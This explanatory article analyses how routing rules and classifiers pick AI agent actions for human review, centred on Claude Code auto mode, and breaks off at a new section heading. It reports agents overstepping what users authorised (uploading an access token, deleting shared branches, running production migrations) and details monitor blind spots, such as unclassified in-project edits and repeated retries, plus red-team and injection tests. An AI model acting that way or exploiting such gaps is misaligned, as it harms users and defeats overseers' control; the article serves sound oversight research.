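# How routing rules decide which AI agent actions humans review, and how their recall limits oversight

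## What a routing rule is and why its recall limits human review

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Here, an "action" is either a single tool call, such as deleting a file, or a single finished decision, such as closing a fraud case.

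Most of these actions are harmless, but a few send a password to a public website or destroy data that nobody meant to lose. A common safeguard is human approval, in which the software pauses, shows a person the proposed action, and continues only if the person agrees. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, distinguishes this approval from review after the fact, where a person inspects the result before the work continues, and from triggers that let the agent run until some signal of risk halts it.

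In Anthropic's random sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic had little view of the systems its customers had built around the model. A human who is in the loop "in some way" also may never have looked at the specific call.

A routing rule is an automated test that picks which of an AI agent's actions go to a person for review. The rest, the unrouted actions, proceed without review. Companies use these rules to avoid asking a person to approve every action. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud division, warns that requiring approval for everything produces rubber-stamp approvals, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that escalates more actions can end up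 less safe because its reviewer tires. Reviewers can't stop an action that never reaches them, so the rule's recall, the share of harmful actions it sends to review, is the upper limit on the share that review can stop.

### Kinds of routing rule

The simplest routing rules are fixed lists that set the level of review for each type of action. AWS suggests a baseline in which an agent may read data freely but needs one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes and stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) draws a similar line between low-risk, reversible actions, which automated policy can handle, and high-impact or irreversible ones, which still need a person. These lists are easy to inspect, but they miss any risk their writers overlooked.

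An operator can instead set a boundary, such as a sandbox, which is a closed-off part of a computer with limited access to files and networks. The agent can act freely inside the sandbox, and only a request to reach outside it triggers review. A spending limit is also a boundary, but it restricts money instead of access to files.

Other rules compute a risk score and send an action to a human when the score crosses a threshold. The score may come from a statistical model or from the agent's own stated confidence. A classifier built on a language model reads the proposed action, often with some of the surrounding conversation, and returns a verdict. AWS advises against letting such a classifier make the final decision if its input includes the same untrusted content as the request it judges, because hostile text in that content could lead it to rate the request as low risk.

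An agent can also bring in a human by asking for help, though it has no reason to ask when it is confidently wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company interprets this as a sign of some calibration about uncertainty, but adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

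Deployed systems can combine several of these tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, gives a rule that escalates an action if any of three conditions holds: its estimated probability of success is below a threshold, it is on a list of irreversible actions, or its cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own. The combined rule misses only the actions that all three conditions miss. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds a trigger based on the whole run, such as unusual behaviour or accumulating cost, which may not be visible in any single action.

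A routing rule's recall also depends on its exceptions. Many approval systems let a reviewer approve a pattern once, then allow every later action that matches it without review. AWS tells its customers not to grant such approvals for all operations of a given type, since they "effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations". These approvals create a coverage gap, a class of actions that the rule never examines, so its recall on them is zero.

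### Recall, precision and base rate

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The routing rule sends 2,000 actions to reviewers, including 80 of the harmful ones.

- The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are harmful: 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.
- *Recall* is the share of the harmful actions that the rule sends on: 80 in 100, or 80%. The other 20% is the *false-negative rate*.
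- *Precision* is the share of the routed actions that are harmful: 80 in 2,000, or 4%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of the harmless actions that the rule sends on anyway: 1,920 in 99,900, or about 1.9%.
- The *escalation rate* is the share of all actions that go to a person, here 2%.

One equation ties most of these together:

escalation rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

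The second term dominates when harm is rare. In the example it accounts for 1,920 of the 2,000 actions in the queue, so reviewers spend 96% of their effort on harmless actions even though the rule flags fewer than one in fifty of them. If the base rate were ten times higher, with the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would rise from 4% to about 30%, although the rule would be no better at telling harmful actions from routine ones. Precision therefore describes the reviewers' queue, and a company can measure it accurately without knowing the rule's recall. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a rule that routed nothing would be correct for 99.9% of the actions in the example and have a recall of zero.

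Recall also depends on which actions the agents take. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran a set of 174 text-matching rules over three collections of labelled agent actions. The rules missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked on two of the collections, one used to tune the rules and one whose failures had prompted additions to them. On the third, which covered areas the default rules did not target, such as cloud identity and databases, they missed 52.9%, or 46 of 87. Nobody was trying to evade the rules in any of the three. Overall recall is an average over classes of harm, weighted by how often each occurs. If 30 of the 100 harmful actions in the invented example fell into a coverage gap, recall would be 70% even if the rules caught all the others.

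Any recall figure depends on who labelled the actions, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* found only moderate agreement among reviewers who labelled 125 actions by hand, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give).

### The ceiling and its arithmetic

For human review to stop a harmful action, the rule must send it on and the reviewer must then stop it. The *reviewer catch rate* is the share of the harmful actions shown to reviewers that they stop. The *end-to-end catch rate*, the share of all harmful actions that rule and reviewer stop together, follows by multiplication:

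end-to-end catch rate = recall × reviewer catch rate

Multiplying recall by the reviewer catch rate doesn't require assuming that the rule and the reviewer err independently, because the catch rate covers only harmful actions that the rule sent to review. Reviewers can stop at most 100% of those actions, so the product can't exceed recall, a limit called the recall ceiling.

In the invented example, perfect reviewers stop 80 of the 100 harmful actions, and reviewers with a 90% catch rate stop 72. Suppose the company has the 90% reviewers and can afford one improvement. Training them to catch every harmful action they review would stop 8 more. Raising the rule's recall to 95% instead would stop 13.5 more, for a total of 85.5.

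Reviewing a random sample of unrouted actions prevents little harm. The 98,000 unrouted actions include 20 harmful ones, about one in 4,900. Reviewing a random 1% of them would add 980 reviews, nearly half the size of the existing queue, and would catch an average of 0.2 harmful actions. Random samples are still useful for estimating recall.

The figure of 85.5 assumes that reviewers stop the same share of the 15 newly routed harmful actions as of the old 80, which may not be true. The previous rule couldn't tell those 15 from routine work, and people may find them hard too. If reviewers stopped only half of them, the total would be 79.5. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own model: a routing rule picks a non-random subset of cases, so the success rate on cases sent to humans can change whenever the rule does.

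Their paper, from the data company Scale AI, writes the ceiling in terms of work done correctly. The reliability of the combined system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of work that the system accepts without review, a is the success rate within that share, and h is the success rate of the work that goes to people. (They write the last quantity with an a and a subscript.) Set h to 1, for flawless reviewers, and R becomes 1 − c × (1 − a). What remains, c × (1 − a), is the unreviewed failures, and better reviewing can't touch them.

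Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent answers a question about a patient's record, and a threshold on its stated confidence decides whether a clinician reviews the case. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Two agents that fail about equally often can therefore differ considerably in how easily a rule finds their failures.

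The same limit applies wherever an early filter feeds a later, more careful stage. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes it in code search, where an agent first picks candidate files and then studies them. The first step caps recall because any file it leaves out is unavailable to every later stage. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes the same structure with a language model as the reviewer. A lightweight check screens each piece of work and passes doubtful ones to a larger model. The paper identifies work wrongly released by the first check as the main risk to reliability, since those errors never reach the second review.

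Published false-negative rates for escalation can be very high. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports a benchmark of credit decisions that includes 3,582 undecidable cases, which should be escalated because not all the necessary data sources responded. A single-pass pipeline that ignored whether the sources had responded decided 55.1% of these cases anyway. Adding a layer that assessed the evidence and tried to recover what was missing reduced that share to 6.5%. Because reviewers see only escalated cases, they could correctly handle at most about 45% of the undecidable cases without the added layer and about 93% with it.

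Higher recall often means more work for human reviewers. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) replayed a script of 43 proposed actions under two versions of a control system. The weaker version checked each action once, when it was proposed, and sent 5 to a human. It let 15 of the 23 actions that should not have gone through take effect. The stricter version tied the check to the state of the case up to the moment of execution, sent 14 actions to a human, and let 1 of the 23 take effect. Because the replay was scripted, its figures are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in practice, but they show that a rule can lose recall by running too early.

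### A fraud agent with perfect precision

A small experiment on payment fraud in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) shows how much precision and recall can differ. The experiment used PaySim, a synthetic set of mobile-money transactions. A conventional classifier first gave each transaction a fraud score between 0 and 1. An agent running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B then investigated the uncertain cases, those with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. It could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the accounts involved, and similar past cases. It had to return one of three verdicts: fraud, not fraud, or escalate.

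Sharma tested the agent on 60 such cases, half of them fraudulent. It classified 39 correctly and never chose to escalate. Labeling every case with a score of 0.5 or more as fraud would have got 43 right, so the agent's investigation slightly reduced accuracy.

Since the agent did not ask for help, Sharma applied a separate rule that sent a case to a human if the agent's verdict contradicted the classifier's and the classifier's score was fairly decisive (at most 0.35 or at least 0.65). The rule flagged 2 of the 60 cases. The agent was wrong on both, so the rule's precision was 100%.

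The rule sent 2 of the 21 errors to human review, a recall of 9.5%. A flawless reviewer could have corrected only those two, raising the number of right answers from 39 to 41. The other 19 errors would still have gone out as automatic decisions.

Loosening the thresholds could have raised the rule's recall to at most 29%. The agent and the classifier disagreed on only eight cases, and the agent was wrong in six of them. Routing all eight to human review would have caught 6 of the agent's 21 errors, at a precision of 75%. In the other 15 errors, the agent and the classifier made the same mistake, so a rule based on disagreement could not have caught them. Sharma notes that every tool available to the agent drew on the same classifier and feature set, which makes shared mistakes unsurprising.

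Even the perfect precision deserves little weight. Sharma devised the rule after inspecting the same 60 cases and calls it exploratory. The rule routed only two cases, too few to establish a rate, and half the sample was fraud, compared with 0.129% of the full data. The experiment illustrates the arithmetic but does not estimate how such a rule would perform in a bank.

### The reviewer's own limit, and what each failure leaves behind

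The share of harmful actions stopped is the rule's recall multiplied by the reviewer catch rate, so it can't exceed the catch rate either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Anthropic ran the study itself and published it to support a move from manual approval to an automated check, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code. If that catch rate is representative, though, reviewers behind a rule with 80% recall would stop about 11 harmful actions in 100. Raising recall to 95% would bring that to about 13. At 80% recall, an extra percentage point of catch rate would stop 0.8 more harmful actions in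 100, compared with about 0.14 for an extra point of recall, so the weaker factor is the one to work on first.

For the same reason, an escalation counts as a catch only if a human acts on it. One of the language models that Yang tested as a judge of agent actions answered "review" on 47 of 560 actions that it should have blocked. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those answers count as catches, but 9.8% if they count as not stopped, which is correct when no human is there to review them.

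The two failures look alike in the formula, but only a reviewer who approves a harmful action leaves a decision that the organisation can check later. AWS tells its customers to log who reviewed each operation, when, and what they decided. A manager can then pull old approvals, have a second person judge them again, and work out how often the first reviewer was wrong. If an action was never routed to a reviewer, the system's activity log may hold the command among 98,000 others, but nobody has judged it and nothing distinguishes it from the rest. Chatrath and colleagues observe that at deployment the success of an individual piece of autonomous work is "generally unknown".

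A company therefore can't calculate recall from its review queue. In the invented example, the queue held 2,000 actions, 80 of them harmful, and reviewers stopped 72 of those. The company would have the same queue whether its agents had taken 100 harmful actions and the rule had sent 80% of them to review, or they had taken 1,000 and the rule had sent 8%.

### When the bound loosens

This derivation of the ceiling assumes that each action can be treated separately and that actions reach a person only through the routing rule. Either or both of these assumptions may be false.

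A reviewer who sees one flagged action may go on to check the rest of the session. If 10 of the 20 missed actions in the example were in sessions where the rule had flagged something else, a reviewer who read those sessions in full could find them, and the most that reviewers could catch would rise from 80 to 90. A reviewer whose prompt shows only a single command can't find the others this way. Actions from earlier in the session have also already run, so the reviewer can at best repair their effects.

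Harm that takes several steps gives the rule several chances. Suppose an agent needs five harmful actions to copy out a customer database, and the rule has a recall of 50% on each, independently. The chance that all five get through is 0.5 to the fifth power, about 3%, so the chance of at least one flag is 97%. A mediocre rule for single actions becomes a good one for sequences. (A flag on the fifth step still comes too late to prevent the first four.)

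Correlated misses reduce or eliminate that gain. If the rule always flags one method of copying data and never flags another, and agents use each method in half of their attempts, recall per action is still 50%. But the rule then flags either all five steps of an attempt or none of them, so the chance of at least one flag is also 50%. In a milder case, recall per step is 90% in half of all attempts and 10% in the other half. The average is again 50%, but the chance of at least one flag over five steps is about 70%.

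Yang measured this kind of correlation for several checks applied to one action, where the same arithmetic applies. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions would together have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent. They missed 5.2%, or 29 of 560. Text-matching rules paired with one of those judges missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. A second check thus seems to add more when it works by a different mechanism. Yang claims only to have found no coupling between the rules and the judges, since the data were too limited to establish independence, and the test involved no attacker looking for actions that both would miss.

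People also learn of harmful actions independently of the rule, such as when a customer complains or a colleague notices that a file is missing. These reports usually come after the damage is done. OpenAI monitors its own staff's sessions with coding agents, and according to IT Brief UK, the company says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't cover incidents that both the monitor and the employees missed.

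Agents repair some of their errors without outside help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that they repaired 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%), typically within two or three steps. Self-repair reduces the harm that results from a given recall, but it doesn't raise the limit that recall places on human review. It also does little for actions that no later step can undo, such as emailing a customer's records to a stranger.

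## Claude Code auto mode: a classifier that decides which actions need a person

Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on a developer's computer. In Manual mode, it asks the developer for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, reviews these actions instead, and few of them reach a person.

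Anthropic introduced auto mode because people approved nearly every permission prompt. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, puts the approval rate at 93%, and by August Anthropic was reporting 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove careless review, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, which is better evidence that people found the prompts a burden.

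The classifier mainly targets what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. In one incident from the company's log, Claude uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, it tried to run migrations, which alter a database's structure or contents, on a production database. Anthropic also tuned the classifier to catch honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy.

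### The path of one action

In another incident in the log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). Claude listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In auto mode, such a command is first checked against the permission rules that users and administrators have written. According to Anthropic, deny rules block matching actions in every mode, and ask rules send matching actions to a person even in auto mode. Allow rules let matching actions run without review. Auto mode keeps narrow allow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, but sets aside any that are broad enough to run arbitrary code. Otherwise, the classifier would never receive the commands that can do the most damage. Anthropic admits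 that its list of overly broad rules is bound to be incomplete. It also found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026.

Auto mode next checks a built-in list of safe tools. Tools that read files, search text or navigate code can't modify anything, so they run without a classifier call. Edits to files inside the project directory also skip the classifier. This keeps routine programming fast, and Anthropic reasons that developers can review the edits through version control, which records each change and lets them reverse it. The exemption doesn't cover the "protected paths" listed in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which auto mode never approves automatically. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still described in-project edits as exempt in October 2026, though its tests of auto mode used another company's model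 as the classifier, so they don't measure the shipped product.

The branch deletion is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier if no rule settles it. So do web requests, calls to outside services, file operations outside the project and the launch of subagents, which are agents that take on part of the job. The classifier's first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the command, it runs. If it does, a second stage reads the same input and reasons step by step before giving the final verdict. Anthropic expects the classifier to block this deletion because the request was vague and the damage irreversible.

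Anthropic says Claude Code denies an action if no verdict arrives, for example because a check on Anthropic's servers times out. A failed check therefore interrupts work but doesn't let an unchecked action run.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes everything else the agent wrote and the output of its tools.

Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming a branch as its own. It also removes tool output, which can contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to redirect the agent. The classifier rarely needs that output. If the agent tries to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can tell that the user didn't ask for this without seeing the web page that prompted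 it.

In Anthropic's tests of two alternative inputs, including the agent's messages and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions users had plainly requested, because its input left out their requests.

Removing tool output also hides information that the classifier sometimes needs. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to make the classifier more resistant to injections. It has since restored some context from other sources. By August, according to Anthropic, the classifier could check whether the destination of a code upload was public or private, and whether a command was about to discard unsaved work.

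The classifier's instructions are a fixed template with three parts that customers can edit: what counts as trusted, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. The defaults include more than twenty rules that block actions such as destroying data, disabling logs, running untrusted code and skipping review on shared systems. The template treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. Anthropic later added "hard denies" for sending code or secrets outside, which the classifier should block even if the user asks for it.

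Inside a subagent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised by the user. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. It also reads the subagent's full history of actions when the work comes back, but a flag at that point only adds a warning to the results.

A separate probe scans tool output for injections before the agent reads it. It adds a warning to suspicious content but doesn't block actions or send them to a person.

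### When a person gets involved

If the classifier blocks the branch deletion, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. The agent may then ask the user. Otherwise, a person gets involved only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, when Claude Code returns to manual approval. If Claude Code is running unattended, it stops instead.

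This routing rule is unusual because it stops an action without waiting for a reviewer. For a single attempt, the end-to-end catch rate is therefore the classifier's recall.

Repeated attempts can lower the catch rate. Suppose an agent kept proposing variants of the same harmful action, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one. There is about a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) that at least one would get through before the third denial brought in a person. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, and Claude has instructions not to do this, so the calculation only illustrates why the limit on denials matters.

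Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, had started building a prototype closer to an ordinary review queue. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer profiles published by Anthropic, the prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% automatically and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou shelved it when auto mode came out. Vorwerck gives no catch rate for Zhou's prototype.

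In Nuro's prototype, a person reviewed every flagged action, while after a flag in auto mode, the agent usually just tries again. If both used the same classifier, human review couldn't stop more harmful actions on the first attempt, but the reviewer could approve harmless actions that auto mode would have blocked.

Some users of auto mode still have a person review certain actions. Zhou switches back to interactive approval when Claude reviews other engineers' code on his behalf, and he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve actions that communicate with other people, such as sending emails.

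### What the second stage gains and loses

In March, Anthropic published error rates for each stage. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real overeager actions, the share missed rose from 6.6% for the first stage alone to 17% for the full pipeline. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

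The second stage checks only the actions that the first stage flags, so it acts as the reviewer, and the combined recall on overeager actions can't exceed the first stage's 93.4%. The second stage upheld about 89% of the correct flags, which lowers the combined recall to 83%.

In exchange, precision rises. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful. If all 100,000 went to this classifier, the first stage alone would block about 93 harmful actions and 8,490 harmless ones, a precision of 1.1%. The full pipeline would block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones, a precision of 17%. Ten more harmful actions would get through, but developers would face roughly 8,100 fewer needless blocks.

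In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

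The 17% figure is uncertain because the sample is small. If it represents 9 misses out of 52, the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions out of 52, which isn't a whole number, so the published rates may be averages over several runs.

The true miss rate may well be higher. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so the classifier may do worse on cases that weren't used to design it.

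Gusto, a business software company, found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect. Denials in normal use show that the classifier intervenes, but their number, like the length of a review queue, doesn't measure recall.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In the experiment where paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (937 of 1,053). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

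| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the company had used the classifier to fill a review queue, and the testers had judged each command as they did in the study, the testers would have stopped 137 commands, or 13%. The classifier's recall capped the possible share at 89%, so the reviewers limited oversight far more than the classifier did. Making the classifier alone perfect would have stopped only 6 more commands, while making the reviewers alone perfect would have stopped 800 more.

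The testers might have been more attentive with a shorter queue. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But even 17% is low, so fatigue over a long session can't fully explain why they missed so many.

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. This fits the earlier suggestion that cases that are hard for a routing rule may also be hard for people, although the 5% figure is based on only 6 catches. The researchers know that 110 commands got past both the testers and the classifier because they planted every one. A company with live traffic would have to estimate that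 number, for instance from the overlap between two detectors.

The study is good evidence that people who click through many prompts in an unfamiliar project miss obvious dangers, though they may take more care with their own code. Bad approvals had no consequences in the test environment, and the testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the results can't show whether the misses came from careless individuals or from a general tendency to approve.

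The 89% also calls for caution because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is judging whether a user has consented to a plausible action. Anthropic doesn't report how many distinct commands it used. If it repeated a small set across testers, the 1,053 trials would reveal less about the classifier than 1,053 different commands would. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in the study, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

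Software developer Simon Willison, writing about the results on his blog the next day, accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He was especially worried about commands that look harmless but run malicious code from an outside package, because he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch them.

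### An independent stress test

An outside test had already produced a much higher miss rate in April. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance requests, which covered deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named a target, how many targets they might match, and how serious a mistake would be.

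The researchers fixed in advance what each request authorised. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's own jobs under that ticket. They placed similar-looking jobs belonging to other people or other tickets alongside the authorised ones, and counted an action as unsafe if it affected any of them. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated test systems, where it attempted 253 actions that would change something.

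Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, compared each action with the fixed rules. A human annotator checked a random sample of 50 of the model's labels and agreed with 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reached the classifier (160 actions) | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 |
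| In-project edits, not classified (93 actions) | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, an end-to-end false-negative rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

The other 93 actions, or 36.8% of the total, never reached the classifier because they were file edits inside the project, which it does not review. An agent can often achieve the same effect by more than one route, and auto mode examined some routes but not others. Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to evade review; it used another tool when one was unavailable.

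Because 51 of the 142 unsafe actions were in the coverage gap, even a perfect classifier would have stopped only 91, or 64%. But most of the shortfall came from the classifier's own errors. If it had examined every action and caught unsafe ones at the same rate as it did outside the gap, it would have stopped about 42 of the 142, or 30%.

Tasks that involved clearing out stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, many of them through the coverage gap. Without those tasks, the miss rate would have been 37 out of 58, or 64%. That is still far above 17%, so the difference between the two published rates doesn't depend on this group.

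Anthropic's 17% and the stress test's 81% can both be correct because they were measured on different sets of harmful actions. Anthropic collected cases in which Claude overstepped while employees used it for real work. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that made overstepping easy and put forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They warn against comparing the two rates directly.

The two rates also have different denominators. Anthropic defines its false-negative rate as the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, while the 81% also includes actions that skip the classifier by design. The stress test counts each action separately, so one session can add several attempts to the total, and it weights minor and serious oversteps equally.

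A company's miss rate would depend on its mix of harmful actions. If nine-tenths of them resembled Anthropic's sample and one-tenth resembled the stress test, auto mode would miss about 23%. If the proportions were reversed, it would miss about 75%. A company can't tell from the published rates which mix is closer to its own.

The stress test also illustrates a drawback of hiding tool output from the classifier. The classifier missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target, compared with 77.6% when the request could match many. Part of that difference comes from the mix of tasks, but Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats large batches as suspicious and doesn't verify whether each target belongs to the user. Checking ownership would require information about the system that the classifier doesn't receive.

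The results come from one agent model, artificial tasks and the version of auto mode available in April. The classifier made little difference to the final outcome on these requests. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks turned off.

### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test whether harmful actions could get past auto mode. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks it had not shared. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unshared attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This improvement is a good sign that the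 changes did more than fit the classifier to the shared examples.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its comparable reviewer, Codex Auto-review. The Claude results are weak evidence about the classifier's recall, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. With permission checks turned off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than one success per 720 attempts.

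### Harm in production sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

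These percentages cover only sessions that another safety pipeline had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so they are not the rates of harm in all manual and auto-mode sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flags all the harmful ones. If it flags 1,000 auto-mode sessions in total but only 381 manual ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes are equally harmful.

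Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, so the comparison can't rule this out. Both percentages also exclude any serious harm the pipeline missed.

People also chose which mode to use. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more work that can go badly wrong, which would raise their rate of serious harm however well people reviewed the actions. Longer sessions may raise the rate for auto mode, because Claude can work for longer without interruption and so has more opportunities to cause harm in each session. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show how much safer, or whether the classifier is the reason.

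### Where auto mode is now the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

According to Anthropic, by November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider, in version 2.1.283 or later. Users can choose another mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Unattended runs start in Manual mode by default. During an unattended run in that mode, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or program approves it. Sessions also start in Manual mode for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American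 health-privacy law.

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, though customers can choose another model. The published test figures from March and April therefore describe an earlier system, and a company that changes the model or edits the blocking rules can't assume that any published recall applies to its version.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who already checked every action carefully. In August, Anthropic reported that the classifier had far outperformed human testers, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

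This advice fits the tester study only if people review a few important actions much more carefully than a stream of routine prompts. That is plausible, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for developers who carefully review changes to their own production systems.

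An organisation can use ask rules to send specific kinds of work to a person and leave the rest to the classifier. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists six decisions for an organisation adopting the tool. The first is which permission mode each group of users should start in, and who may change it.

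## Codex Auto-review: a sandbox boundary as the routing rule

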